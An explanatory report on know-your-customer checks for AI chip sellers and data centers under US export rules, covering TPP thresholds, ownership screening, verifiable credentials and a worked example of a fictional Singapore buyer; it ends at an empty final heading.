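# Know-your-customer checks for AI compute and reusable verified credentials

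## Customer checks on AI compute: what they are and who makes them

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a firm finds out and verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with what it buys. Banks have made these checks for decades, and in the past few years researchers and regulators have come to want them from firms that supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Customers get compute by buying chips from chip sellers (manufacturers, server makers and distributors) or by renting time on chips in someone else's data center from cloud providers. Under US export rules, chip sellers and data centers abroad are now expected to check their customers. The latest such rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency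 that writes and enforces export controls.

### One chip, from designer to renter

When an AI chip is made, the foundry checks the company that designed it. Nvidia, for example, designs chips but has no factory of its own, so a foundry makes the silicon and a packaging firm turns it into a finished part. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips could design its own and order them from a foundry outside China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the November 2026 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had already added procedures for foundries and packaging firms.

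Nvidia then sells the chip. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* lists direct customers including distributors, server makers, system integrators (firms that assemble complete installations), cloud providers and AI developers. When a large cloud provider buys directly, Nvidia knows whose data center the chip is meant for. When a server maker buys, Nvidia has to work out who the end customer is. For fiscal 2026, it estimated that 76% of its data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan traced to end customers in the United States and Europe. This estimate does not show who uses any particular chip.

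Few firms buy directly from the chip maker. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Identifying these customers is not hard, but identifying buyers gets harder further down the supply chain. Suppose a server maker builds the chip into a server and sells it to a distributor. The server maker knows the distributor and the address on the shipping papers. The distributor then sells the server to a data center operator, or to a firm that presents itself as one, and knows little about the operator's own clients.

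The operator then rents out the machine. Lawyers call this remote access, which means using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the hardware (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The operator can see much more than the sellers before it, because it has the contract, the bills and basic technical data on how the hardware runs. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a provider could probably use this information to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the job has used. The operator cannot normally see the customer's code or data. If the renter resells the capacity, only the renter knows who is using it.

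In this chain, four contracts separate Nvidia from the renter, and each firm knows well only the parties it contracts with. The November 2026 rule therefore pushes the chip seller to obtain information on the checks that the data center has made on its clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may give suppliers no right to that information. So a chip seller often has to judge a check that another firm made, even when no reusable credential is involved.

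### What the check asks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts a list of questions from banking for cloud providers, and most of it would suit a chip seller too. To identify the customer, the provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number and the names of its directors and senior managers. A forger can supply all of these, so the provider must then verify them by looking the company up in government registries and comparing the names with official lists. One such list is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that may not receive controlled goods without a license.

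Checking ownership takes longer. The provider has to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, through however many layers of ownership. Egan and Heim use the definition from the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, which counts anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25% of the ownership interests. They propose that providers record each beneficial owner's name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an identity number.

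Export law adds a corporate question to this personal one, which is whether the customer is a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A firm with a Singapore registration, Singaporean directors and a parent in Shenzhen is therefore restricted, but a check of its registration certificate alone would miss this.

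The last question is what the customer will do with the compute. A chip seller wants to know where the chips will be installed and what they will be used for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists model training, cloud services and data analytics as typical answers, and also calls for the facility's address. A cloud provider wants to know what the renter will run and whether it will sublet. These answers are harder to check than the others the customer gives. Egan and Heim concede that a provider may struggle to verify a statement of purpose, partly because training a model and running one both use a great deal of compute, and partly because some providers sell services designed so that the provider cannot see what customers run. They suggest starting from what the provider already knows: the type of cluster, how its chips are connected, and the hours used.

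Anything in these answers that does not fit is a red flag, a warning sign the seller must resolve before going ahead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that the exporter finish by attesting to BIS, on a standard form, that it has screened the customer against the lists, verified the beneficial owners and resolved any red flags.

### Where the practice comes from

KYC began in banking as a defense against money laundering and terrorist financing. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act and the later USA PATRIOT Act require banks to identify customers, assess their risk, examine high-risk customers more closely, verify beneficial owners, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. The Financial Action Task Force, which the Group of 7 set up in 1989, sets standards that member countries write into their own laws.

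The record of KYC in finance is more mixed than *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests when it calls KYC for compute "a natural extension of its success in finance". According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people broke their deposits into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring, which Congress eventually made a crime. A developer could similarly split a big computing job among several cloud providers. Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022, though this covers all their efforts against financial crime,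 not just customer checks.

The comparison with banks also fits cloud providers better than chip sellers. A bank holds the account, watches money move through it and can freeze it. A cloud provider is in much the same position because it can cut off a renter at any time. A chip seller cannot recall the chips or control their use once they have left the country, so it has to gather most of its information before the sale.

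### Why check the buyers of compute at all

The current US rules are mainly meant to prevent evasion of export controls. Restricted companies cannot buy the most advanced chips without a license, but they could rent them abroad, or have a middleman buy them and ship them on. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of chip importers as controls on China tightened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that such controls assume someone can verify the end use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from getting the same compute through the cloud, but provide no way to do any of these. A customer check fills part of this gap by verifying what buyers say about themselves before the chips ship, and the most important thing to verify for this purpose is who owns the buyer.

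Malicious use is a wider worry, because a dangerous customer may not be Chinese or even foreign. BIS says advanced models could assist with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and Egan and Heim add non-state groups to the list of possible users. To detect malicious use, the check relies on the customer's stated purpose, which is its weakest part. Egan and Heim also admit that some specialized models useful for designing biochemical weapons need little compute, so a scheme that covers only large customers would miss them.

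Customer checks could also help governments monitor large training runs. Officials otherwise depend heavily on what AI companies choose to tell them, as Heim and colleagues note, and companies have growing reasons to tell less. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large data centers. Few firms can supply that, and those firms already record usage for billing. Governments could use these records to see who is training frontier models and on what scale. For this purpose, measuring compute matters as much as verifying identity. Companies that train models in their own data centers have no outside customer to check, so Heim and colleagues want such in-house use to count as well.

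### Identifying, authorizing, monitoring

People in this field use "KYC" for several different acts, which causes confusion. Identifying a customer means establishing its name, owners and declared business. Authorizing a purchase means deciding that a particular customer may have a given quantity of certain chips at a given location. The seller can sometimes decide this alone, but sometimes needs a license from BIS. Under the November 2026 rule, for example, a shipment to Malaysia needs a license whenever the recipient has no US headquarters or US parent, even if the recipient passes every identity check.

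Monitoring takes place after delivery. It is needed because an operator with no restricted clients in March can sign one in September without changing its owners or chips, and an identity check made in March could not have caught this. The November 2026 rule also covers this case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can come under a new license requirement if the operator starts using them to give restricted companies enough compute. The operator is much better placed to monitor this later use than the firm that sold it the servers.

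### A check that travels

A verified credential is a signed, machine-checkable statement by an issuer that it has verified certain facts about a customer. These credentials usually use the format in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), written for the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. The standard's term is "verifiable credential". Three parties are involved, as with a driver's license. The licensing office tests the driver and issues the license, the driver carries it, and the car rental desk inspects it without retesting the driver.

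With compute, the issuer might be an auditor or a government agency. It makes the full check, records the facts it has verified and signs them with a secret digital key. The holder is the customer, such as a data center operator, which keeps this signed credential and presents it when buying. The verifier is the seller. Its software uses the issuer's published key to confirm that the signature is genuine and the text is unaltered. It then checks whether the credential has expired or the issuer has revoked it (withdrawn it early).

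Sporny and colleagues state that verification shows that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer, but does not test whether the statement is true. The seller must still decide whether to trust the issuer on that point.

*Verifiable Credentials Use Cases* (Otto, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how a customer could reuse a verified credential. In its invented example, a woman opens an account at a Finnish bank, which checks her identity and issues her a credential that other financial institutions can accept as sufficient verification. The example depends on the fact that every bank in Finland must make KYC checks, so the second bank has a fair idea of what the first one did. In a companion example, a customer closes his account and the bank has to revoke the credential.

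An operator that buys servers from four suppliers in a year may have to give each one the same incorporation papers and ownership chart, and four compliance departments will verify them. A single thorough check, recorded in a signed credential that the operator can show to each seller, would avoid most of that work. But each seller is responsible for its own sale, and the operator may have acquired a new parent company or new tenants between sales. Sellers therefore need to know when they can rely on an earlier check and when they must check again.

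## What US export rules now require of chip sellers and data centers

How far a seller can rely on someone else's customer check depends on what the law requires of the seller. BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which products need a license and for which countries, users and uses. They apply when someone exports a product from the United States, reexports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.

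The November 2026 rule rewrote parts of the EAR. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. Shipments already on their way on November 19 can go ahead under the old rules if they are complete by December 19. The rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 Biden administration framework that BIS never enforced. That framework would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide.

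A compliance officer at a chip seller can first check the product and its destination, then the buyer, and then the clients of the data center where the chips will run. A sale that passes one check can still need a license under the next.

### Product and destination

BIS assigns an Export Control Classification Number to each product it controls by name. The November 2026 rule covers advanced chips (3A090), except the high-bandwidth memory in 3A090.c, and computers and servers that contain those chips (4A090). It also covers related software and technology, and products in other categories that contain such chips (the ".z" entries).

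These controls also apply to foreign-made servers that contain American chips. The EAR normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled US parts (the de minimis provisions). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a reexporter loses this exemption if it has reason to know that the finished product will be put to the restricted use. A Taiwanese server maker that uses Nvidia chips therefore has to make much the same inquiries as a seller shipping from California.

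Chip exports to some countries need a license whatever the chips are for. The Bureau of Industry and Security added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to this group because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. In reviewing applications for these countries, it considers US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely it cooperates on enforcement. The Bureau has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or stricter chip controls.

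Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that, besides covering those five countries, the rule restores earlier license requirements for three existing country groups, which the EAR label D:1, D:4 and D:5. Holland & Knight also names the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies, but BIS's summary does not mention the country. The UAE belongs to group D:4, which probably explains the difference. A seller shipping there should read the amended section 742.6 before assuming that no license is needed.

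Sales to the five named countries are exempt if the recipient is headquartered in the US or has a US ultimate parent, but the seller must report each exempt sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further end users, the product and its classification, its TPP (the measure of computing power explained below), the quantity and the date. The seller must therefore find out who ultimately owns the recipient even when the sale is exempt.

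This exemption removes only the license requirement based on the destination country. An American cloud provider can receive chips at its data center in Johor, Malaysia, without a country license. It may still need a license under section 744.24, the new control on data centers, because that section has no exception for American operators, as WilmerHale points out.

### How much compute reaches restricted companies

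Section 744.24 applies in every country outside the United States. A seller needs a license when it knows that covered products are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of compute to or for restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the summed total processing performance of a group of chips. BIS will decide applications case by case, and the EAR's usual license exceptions are not available.

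The relevant countries are Macau and the 22 under US arms embargoes (group D:5 in the EAR). The list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua. Morrison Foerster adds that Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose. A data center therefore needs to screen its clients for parent companies in all of these places, not only in mainland China.

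To find a chip's TPP, take its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations in trillions per second, double it, and multiply by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100 this gives 15,832, which corresponds to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96. A restricted company could therefore have 757 H100s (11,984,824 TPP) without crossing the line, and the 758th would take it to 12,000,656. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* makes the same calculation for other hardware:

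| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s. In May 2025, BIS guidance focused exporters' scrutiny on data centers above 10 megawatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so the 95 servers that cross the new threshold need about 1 megawatt. A seller that still scrutinizes only very large sites will miss many that the new rule covers.

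The threshold applies to the computing power restricted companies can use, regardless of the data center's size. Suppose an operator in Japan has 20,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese client. The client has access to 7.9 million TPP, and section 744.24 requires no license. If the client rents 800, its access rises to 12.7 million TPP and the operator's next purchase of servers needs a license, even though 96% of the site serves other customers. TPP measures speed, so 800 chips rented for a weekend have the same aggregate TPP as 800 rented for three years.

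According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it is not clear from the rule whether an operator must add together the compute it provides to several restricted clients at one site. If one Chinese company rents 500 H100s and an unrelated one rents 400, each is below the threshold, but their combined 14.2 million TPP is above it. The cautious course is to add them, since the threshold refers to compute provided to "companies" in the plural, and to record the method used.

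The rule also adds up a client's access across linked data centers, so operators cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a client over several buildings. Data centers are linked if physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Four hundred H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia count together if the client can use them as one pool. Large cloud providers routinely move work between sites, so some will have to work out which parts of their networks count as linked before they can give a seller a figure.

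The rules exempt one use, commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online store. A data center may provide any amount of compute to a restricted company that uses it only for such a system, and the seller has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption covers systems that rank or filter existing content but not those that generate new content. It does not apply if an online retailer also runs a chatbot on the same servers.

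### An older test: who rents more than half

BIS now says that another section of the EAR covers rented compute. Section 744.23(a)(3), in force since 2023, requires a license to ship advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" that is restricted. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS states that this includes sales where a restricted company is the direct or indirect buyer, or is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data center. Primary means more than 50% of total compute. Many companies had thought the section applied only if the restricted company received or used the hardware.

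As BIS describes it, this test has no minimum size. A small operator with 300 H100s that rents 200 to a Chinese client provides only 3.2 million TPP, about a quarter of the new threshold. But the client has two thirds of the site, so the chips needed a license under section 744.23. The Japanese operator's client uses only 800 of 20,000 chips, or 4% of the site, but those 800 chips exceed 12 million TPP. A seller therefore needs to know how much compute restricted clients can use at each data center and what share of the site's total that is.

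### Clients who work for someone else

The threshold covers compute provided "to or for" restricted companies, and the word "for" makes the check much harder. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the preamble extends the control to a data center whose unrestricted client trains or helps train AI models for a restricted company, or provides models to one.

A German AI developer with a German parent and German owners could rent 1,000 B200s from a data center in Norway and pass an ordinary ownership check. But if it used the chips to train a model under contract for a company in Shenzhen, the data center would be providing compute for a restricted company, and the chip seller would need a license if it knew this. Only the developer's customer list would reveal the problem, and the developer has no contract with the chip seller and may regard that list as confidential.

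Providing a model to a restricted company is an even wider category than training one for it. Many AI developers sell access to the same model to customers around the world, some of whom may have a parent company in a restricted country. It is hard to say how much of such a developer's compute a data center should count toward the 12 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that operators may have to amend their contracts with clients, and clients their terms with their own customers, to get the information they need.

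### What the seller has to find out

These requirements depend on what the seller knows. Under the EAR, a seller has knowledge if it is aware of a fact or aware that the fact is highly probable. A seller with good reason to suspect that a tenant is Chinese therefore can't avoid the requirements by not asking.

Under Note 3 to section 744.24, a seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge must "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data center's own KYC checks. The information must cover whether any of the data center's customers is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that BIS included ownership to stop companies from getting around the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

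If the data center cannot or will not answer, the seller has a red flag. Unless the seller resolves it before going ahead, the law presumes that the seller knew of the restricted use, so the sale needs a license. Ordinarily, an enforcement agency has to find evidence that a seller knew something, but here the unresolved red flag is enough unless the seller rebuts the presumption. The seller may be able to resolve the red flag from other sources, such as company registries or an independent audit of the data center.

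The ownership question in Note 3 is broader than the definition of a restricted company. For example, a cloud reseller headquartered in Singapore might be owned 70% by its founder and 30% by a Chinese investor. Because neither its headquarters nor a parent company is in China, it is not restricted on the face of section 744.24. But a data center that answers Note 3 properly will have to disclose the Chinese investor. The seller then has to find out whether the investor controls the reseller in some other way, such as through board seats or a veto.

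Law firms differ on which companies the license requirement covers. Holland & Knight thinks the note appears to extend "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement as covering companies located in a restricted country, or owned or controlled by persons there. That is broader than the text, since BIS's own description of section 744.24 mentions only the headquarters of the company and of its ultimate parent. A seller that collects enough information to satisfy the broader reading will also satisfy the narrower one.

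The note leaves the seller to judge how much information is "sufficient". It refers to information about the data center's checks, so a data center might argue that it can describe its procedures and results without naming every client. Many will want to withhold names because client lists are commercially sensitive and the seller may also supply their competitors. But a seller that accepts only the data center's assurance has little evidence to show BIS if a restricted tenant turns up later. A signed credential could provide stronger evidence without revealing the full client list, although the note does not guarantee that BIS would accept one.

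BIS can also tell a company by letter that particular products need a license for a particular customer or destination. The requirement then applies regardless of what the company knows or what its own checks find.

### After delivery

According to National Law Review and Jones Day, a seller that ships without a license must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will require authorization from BIS, and that whoever makes the change must obtain it. The seller must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. A data center operator with no American lawyers may first learn of these duties from a notice in its purchase documents.

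An operator has this duty even if it did not buy its chips from an American seller. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, and this applies to whoever has the hardware, including an operator that did not help import it. Suppose an operator in France lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 and rented 700 of them, or 11.1 million TPP, to a Chinese company. If the client asks for another 100 in January 2027, the operator needs a license before agreeing, even though the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner.

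So operators need to keep a running total of the compute available to restricted clients and know when a client changes owners. If a Chinese company buys a British client that rents 900 H100s, the operator's total goes from zero to 14.2 million TPP on the day the deal closes, even though neither the operator nor the seller has done anything.

Data centers that served restricted companies before November 19 have a separate deadline. To keep providing those companies with a "significant volume" of compute, they must obtain a license within 90 days, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates as February 17, 2027. Applying by that date is not enough, and BIS has not promised to decide in time. An operator without a license by then must stop the service or risk restrictions on its future chip supply.

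The rule does not define "significant volume". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. That is the sensible reading because BIS uses the same phrase when it summarizes the new control. It is also uncertain which arrangements qualify for the 90 days, for example when a client signed in October but started using the chips in December. A contract signed after November 19 gets no extra time.

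### What the rule leaves out

Section 744.24 does not cover a Chinese company that rents 5,000 B200s in Virginia. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country, and chips that a seller has installed in the United States have never been exported. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* finds that the wording of Note 3 and the preamble supports this reading, because both refer to data centers abroad. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, but the November 2026 rule does not require this.

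A data center in Malaysia has to turn a restricted company away or apply for a license, while a competitor in Virginia can accept the same company as a client without breaching section 744.24. This is an odd gap in a rule meant to keep large amounts of compute away from such companies. It probably exists because export controls apply to goods that leave the country.

The threshold also leaves out smaller users. A restricted company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without any operator exceeding 12 million TPP. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centers but not across one client's contracts with independent operators. An operator cannot know about the other contracts unless the client discloses them.

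### Licensed sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sets the terms on which the bureau will consider licenses to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. Several terms protect American buyers. For instance, a seller may not ship more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States, and production for China must not take foundry capacity away from American orders.

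One of the license terms published in the Federal Register requires the ultimate consignee, the party that finally receives the chips, to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The application must describe these procedures and list remote users from eight countries.

This check has a different purpose from the one in section 744.24. A Chinese cloud provider that buys H200s under such a license has to screen out parties that part 744 of the EAR prohibits, such as companies on the Entity List. The provider is itself a restricted company, as are most of its clients, so excluding clients for being Chinese would rule out nearly all of them. A data center in Singapore could let a small private company from Shanghai use its chips only within the 12 million threshold, but a licensed provider in Shanghai could serve the same company freely if the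 company is on no list and has no prohibited use.

In its license application, the American seller has to describe procedures that a company in China will carry out after the chips arrive. The seller can read the procedures and ask for the list of users, but it cannot easily test whether the company turns anyone away, and BIS will have the same difficulty.

### Companies that listed firms own

Every seller also has to screen the parties to a sale against the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which would have required sellers to check who owns those parties as well as their names. The rule extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which listed parties hold at least 50%. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), it covers owners on the Entity List, on a separate list of military end users, and on some sanctions lists.

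The rule counts indirect holdings and adds together the stakes of separate owners. If one listed company owns 30% of a data center operator and another owns 25%, their combined 55% brings the operator under the restrictions, although neither company controls it alone. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) restated the rule, an unlisted company that is restricted because of its owners can also pass the restrictions on to a company it owns. If a listed firm owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, B is covered even though the listed firm's economic share of B is only 25%.

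The Affiliates Rule is not in effect in December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, after a trade agreement between the United States and China. On November 9, 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS published *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule on hold until January 10, 2027. The new date matches an extension of the trade arrangement. Dechert notes that BIS has not changed the rule and that the rule will return after the suspension unless BIS acts.

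A seller that checks a customer in December should therefore record every owner's percentage, even though no rule currently requires the 50% test. If its file records only "no listed parties found", the seller will have to repeat the check if the rule returns in January. Note 3 requires much of the same information, but the two rules can lead to different results. If two listed Chinese companies each own 20% of a Singapore firm, together they hold 40%, which is below the Affiliates Rule's 50% threshold. A data center renting to that firm would still have to report both stakes under Note 3.

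### The dispute over BIS's authority

For years BIS told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. In advice that WilmerHale quotes, BIS said that a provider of computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to the user, so the service falls outside the EAR. The November 2026 rule is hard to reconcile with that advice. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", but WilmerHale says it appears to expand BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

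The Act allows BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and to restrict them for particular end uses. Requiring a license for a chip sale because of what the buyer will do with the chips fits that authority well. The duty on operators is harder to defend, because an operator that gives a Chinese client access to another hundred chips ships nothing, and BIS can regulate it only by treating the change of use as a transfer. The 90-day deadline is harder still to defend, because WilmerHale finds that the rule does not identify which prohibition the required license would lift. A court might accept the duty on sellers and reject part of the duty on operators.

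BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud services. WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed a new law to do so. The bill received some support from both parties but has not become law, and BIS has now acted without it. BIS could answer that an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it already has, but its support for the bill makes it harder to argue that the power was always obvious.

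The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Agencies do not usually announce that someone else wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue this one. This does not make the rule invalid, but it leaves companies less sure how BIS will interpret the unclear parts.

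BIS's reading of section 744.23 is the most contentious point because it also applies to past sales. BIS says the section "is not, and has never been" limited to sales in which a restricted company receives or uses the hardware. Under this reading, a seller that shipped chips to a Malaysian data center in 2024 may have broken the law if it knew that a Chinese company would rent most of the capacity. BIS advises companies to disclose violations voluntarily.

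The wording gives BIS an argument, because "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity". But *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented compute, and that data centers grew up across Southeast Asia on the understanding that renting to Chinese clients was lawful. BIS's published advice on cloud services supported that understanding. A company that relied on it has a good case that it lacked fair notice, but may have to make that case in an enforcement proceeding.

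Sellers and operators with sales since October 2023 now have to decide whether to review them. The first sales to check are those to data centers where a restricted company used more than half of the compute or paid for the hardware through someone else. A seller that finds such a sale must either disclose it under an interpretation it may think is wrong or stay silent about a transaction that BIS has publicly described as a violation.

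## Making a full check, and sorting its findings by how long they last

Suppose Merbau AI, a fictional young company in Singapore, orders fifty servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips in each. The 400 chips total 14.4 million TPP, which is more than a data center may provide to restricted companies without a license. Merbau will install the servers in a hall that it rents from a data center in Singapore, so it is a customer of both the seller and the data center. It belongs to a holding company, Merbau Holdings, and has two clients, a hospital group in Australia and an online retailer in Jakarta.

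Singapore is one of the five countries that BIS added in November, and Merbau is not American, so the seller needs a license for this order whatever the check finds. The seller still has to make the check, because it needs the facts for the license application and must find out how much of the compute will be used by restricted companies.

Much of the check follows BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It is only guidance, so a seller may work differently, but a seller that skips a step should be ready to explain why. The guidance is eighteen months older than the November 2026 rule and no longer fits well in one area, the customer's own clients.

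### Does the company exist, and who signs for it?

The seller asks for a copy of the business license and then looks Merbau up in Singapore's company register, because a copy is easy to alter. The copy and the register should show the same name, number, address and date of incorporation.

Merbau was founded in March 2024, which needs explaining because BIS tells sellers to look closely at customers founded after October 2022, when it first restricted these chips. BIS also counts it as a red flag if a customer received no advanced chips before then. A middleman set up to get around the controls would be young and have no purchase history, but so would nearly every AI startup. Merbau can answer with evidence that a shell company would struggle to produce, such as two years of cloud bills, a working product and engineers with traceable careers. The seller should also read every language version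 of Merbau's website, since BIS warns of differences between English and non-English versions.

Registration proves that an entity is a legal person that can sign a contract and be sued, but gives very little evidence of whether it runs an actual business.

BIS suggests that the customer certify its answers, giving the signer's name, title, phone number and email address. The signature binds Merbau only if the signer is authorized to sign for the company, so the seller should check that the signer is a registered director or ask for a board resolution. It should then call the company on a number it found independently, in case someone is impersonating a director. An authorized director can still lie, but the seller then has a record of who made the statement and some evidence of its own good faith.

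### Screening names and addresses

The US government publishes a Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons, the State Department's list of parties barred from the arms trade, and other lists. The seller screens Merbau, its holding company, the directors, the signer, the data center and the freight company against this list. Later steps identify more names (investors, clients, whoever pays), which the seller also has to screen, so this step isn't finished until the others are.

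Addresses matter as much as names. BIS treats it as a red flag if a customer's address is the same as a listed party's or similar to it, or if the supposed end user's address is a law office or a virtual office. Merbau's registered address is that of a corporate services firm that hosts several hundred companies. This is common and often innocent, and the seller can resolve it by asking where the engineers work and seeing the lease.

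A clean result shows only that no name matched an entry on the day of the search. A search can miss a listed name because Chinese names have several spellings in Latin letters. The owners of a listed company can also register a new company under a name that no list contains. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a company can pass even if a listed firm owns most of it.

### Who owns the company

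The register shows that Merbau Holdings owns all of Merbau AI, but the seller learns almost nothing from this. The seller has to ask for the holding company's own share register and shareholder agreement, and then do the same for each shareholder that is itself a company or a fund.

In this example, the founder, a Singaporean, holds 58% of Merbau Holdings. A venture fund in Singapore holds 24%, and an electronics company in Shenzhen holds 18%. Half of the fund's money comes from an investor in Hong Kong, which counts as part of China here.

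On these facts, Merbau is not a restricted company, because its headquarters is in Singapore and it has no parent company in China. If the Shenzhen company held the 58%, all 400 chips would be going to a restricted company, even though they would be in Singapore. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licenses for these chips wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law (2026), a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The blog advises exporters to trace ownership all the way up. The chips would also be going to a restricted company if Merbau Holdings were the group's top company and its managers ran it from Hong Kong. A seller should therefore ask where the top company's managers work as well as where it is registered.

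But to satisfy Note 3, the seller also needs to know whether a data center's customers have any direct or indirect owner in a restricted country. Many forms don't collect enough information to determine this. Edgevana, which sells GPU computing, promises in its *Export-compliance KYC* that a customer can "verify once" with a questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes. Under beneficial ownership, Edgevana asks for "Anyone holding 25% or more".

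Merbau could fill this in honestly and name only the founder. The Shenzhen company's 18% and the fund's 24% are both below the cutoff, so nobody would ask who invested in the fund. Yet Chinese investors hold 18% of Merbau directly and another 12% through the fund (half of 24%). Their combined 30% is above the cutoff, but the form would show none of it. In the extreme case, five Chinese companies with 20% each would own all of Merbau, and the ownership section would be empty.

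Edgevana reviews each form before it clears a buyer, and a reviewer could ask for more information. But the reviewer has no way of knowing that there is an 18% shareholder to ask about.

The cutoff comes from banking, where it makes sense because banks want to know who is behind an account, and someone with 18% of a company rarely runs it. Note 3 has a different purpose, and BIS set no minimum stake in it. A better request for Merbau would be: "List every direct or indirect owner in these countries, whatever the size of the stake, and anyone there who can appoint a director, veto a decision or convert a loan into shares."

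Even that question cannot always be answered in full. If one of Merbau's investors were a company traded on a stock exchange, some of its thousands of shareholders would certainly live in China, and no one could list them all. BIS has not said how far up the chain of owners a seller must go, so a sensible seller records where its search stopped and why. An ownership chart also won't show that someone secretly holds shares on another person's behalf.

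### Where the chips will run

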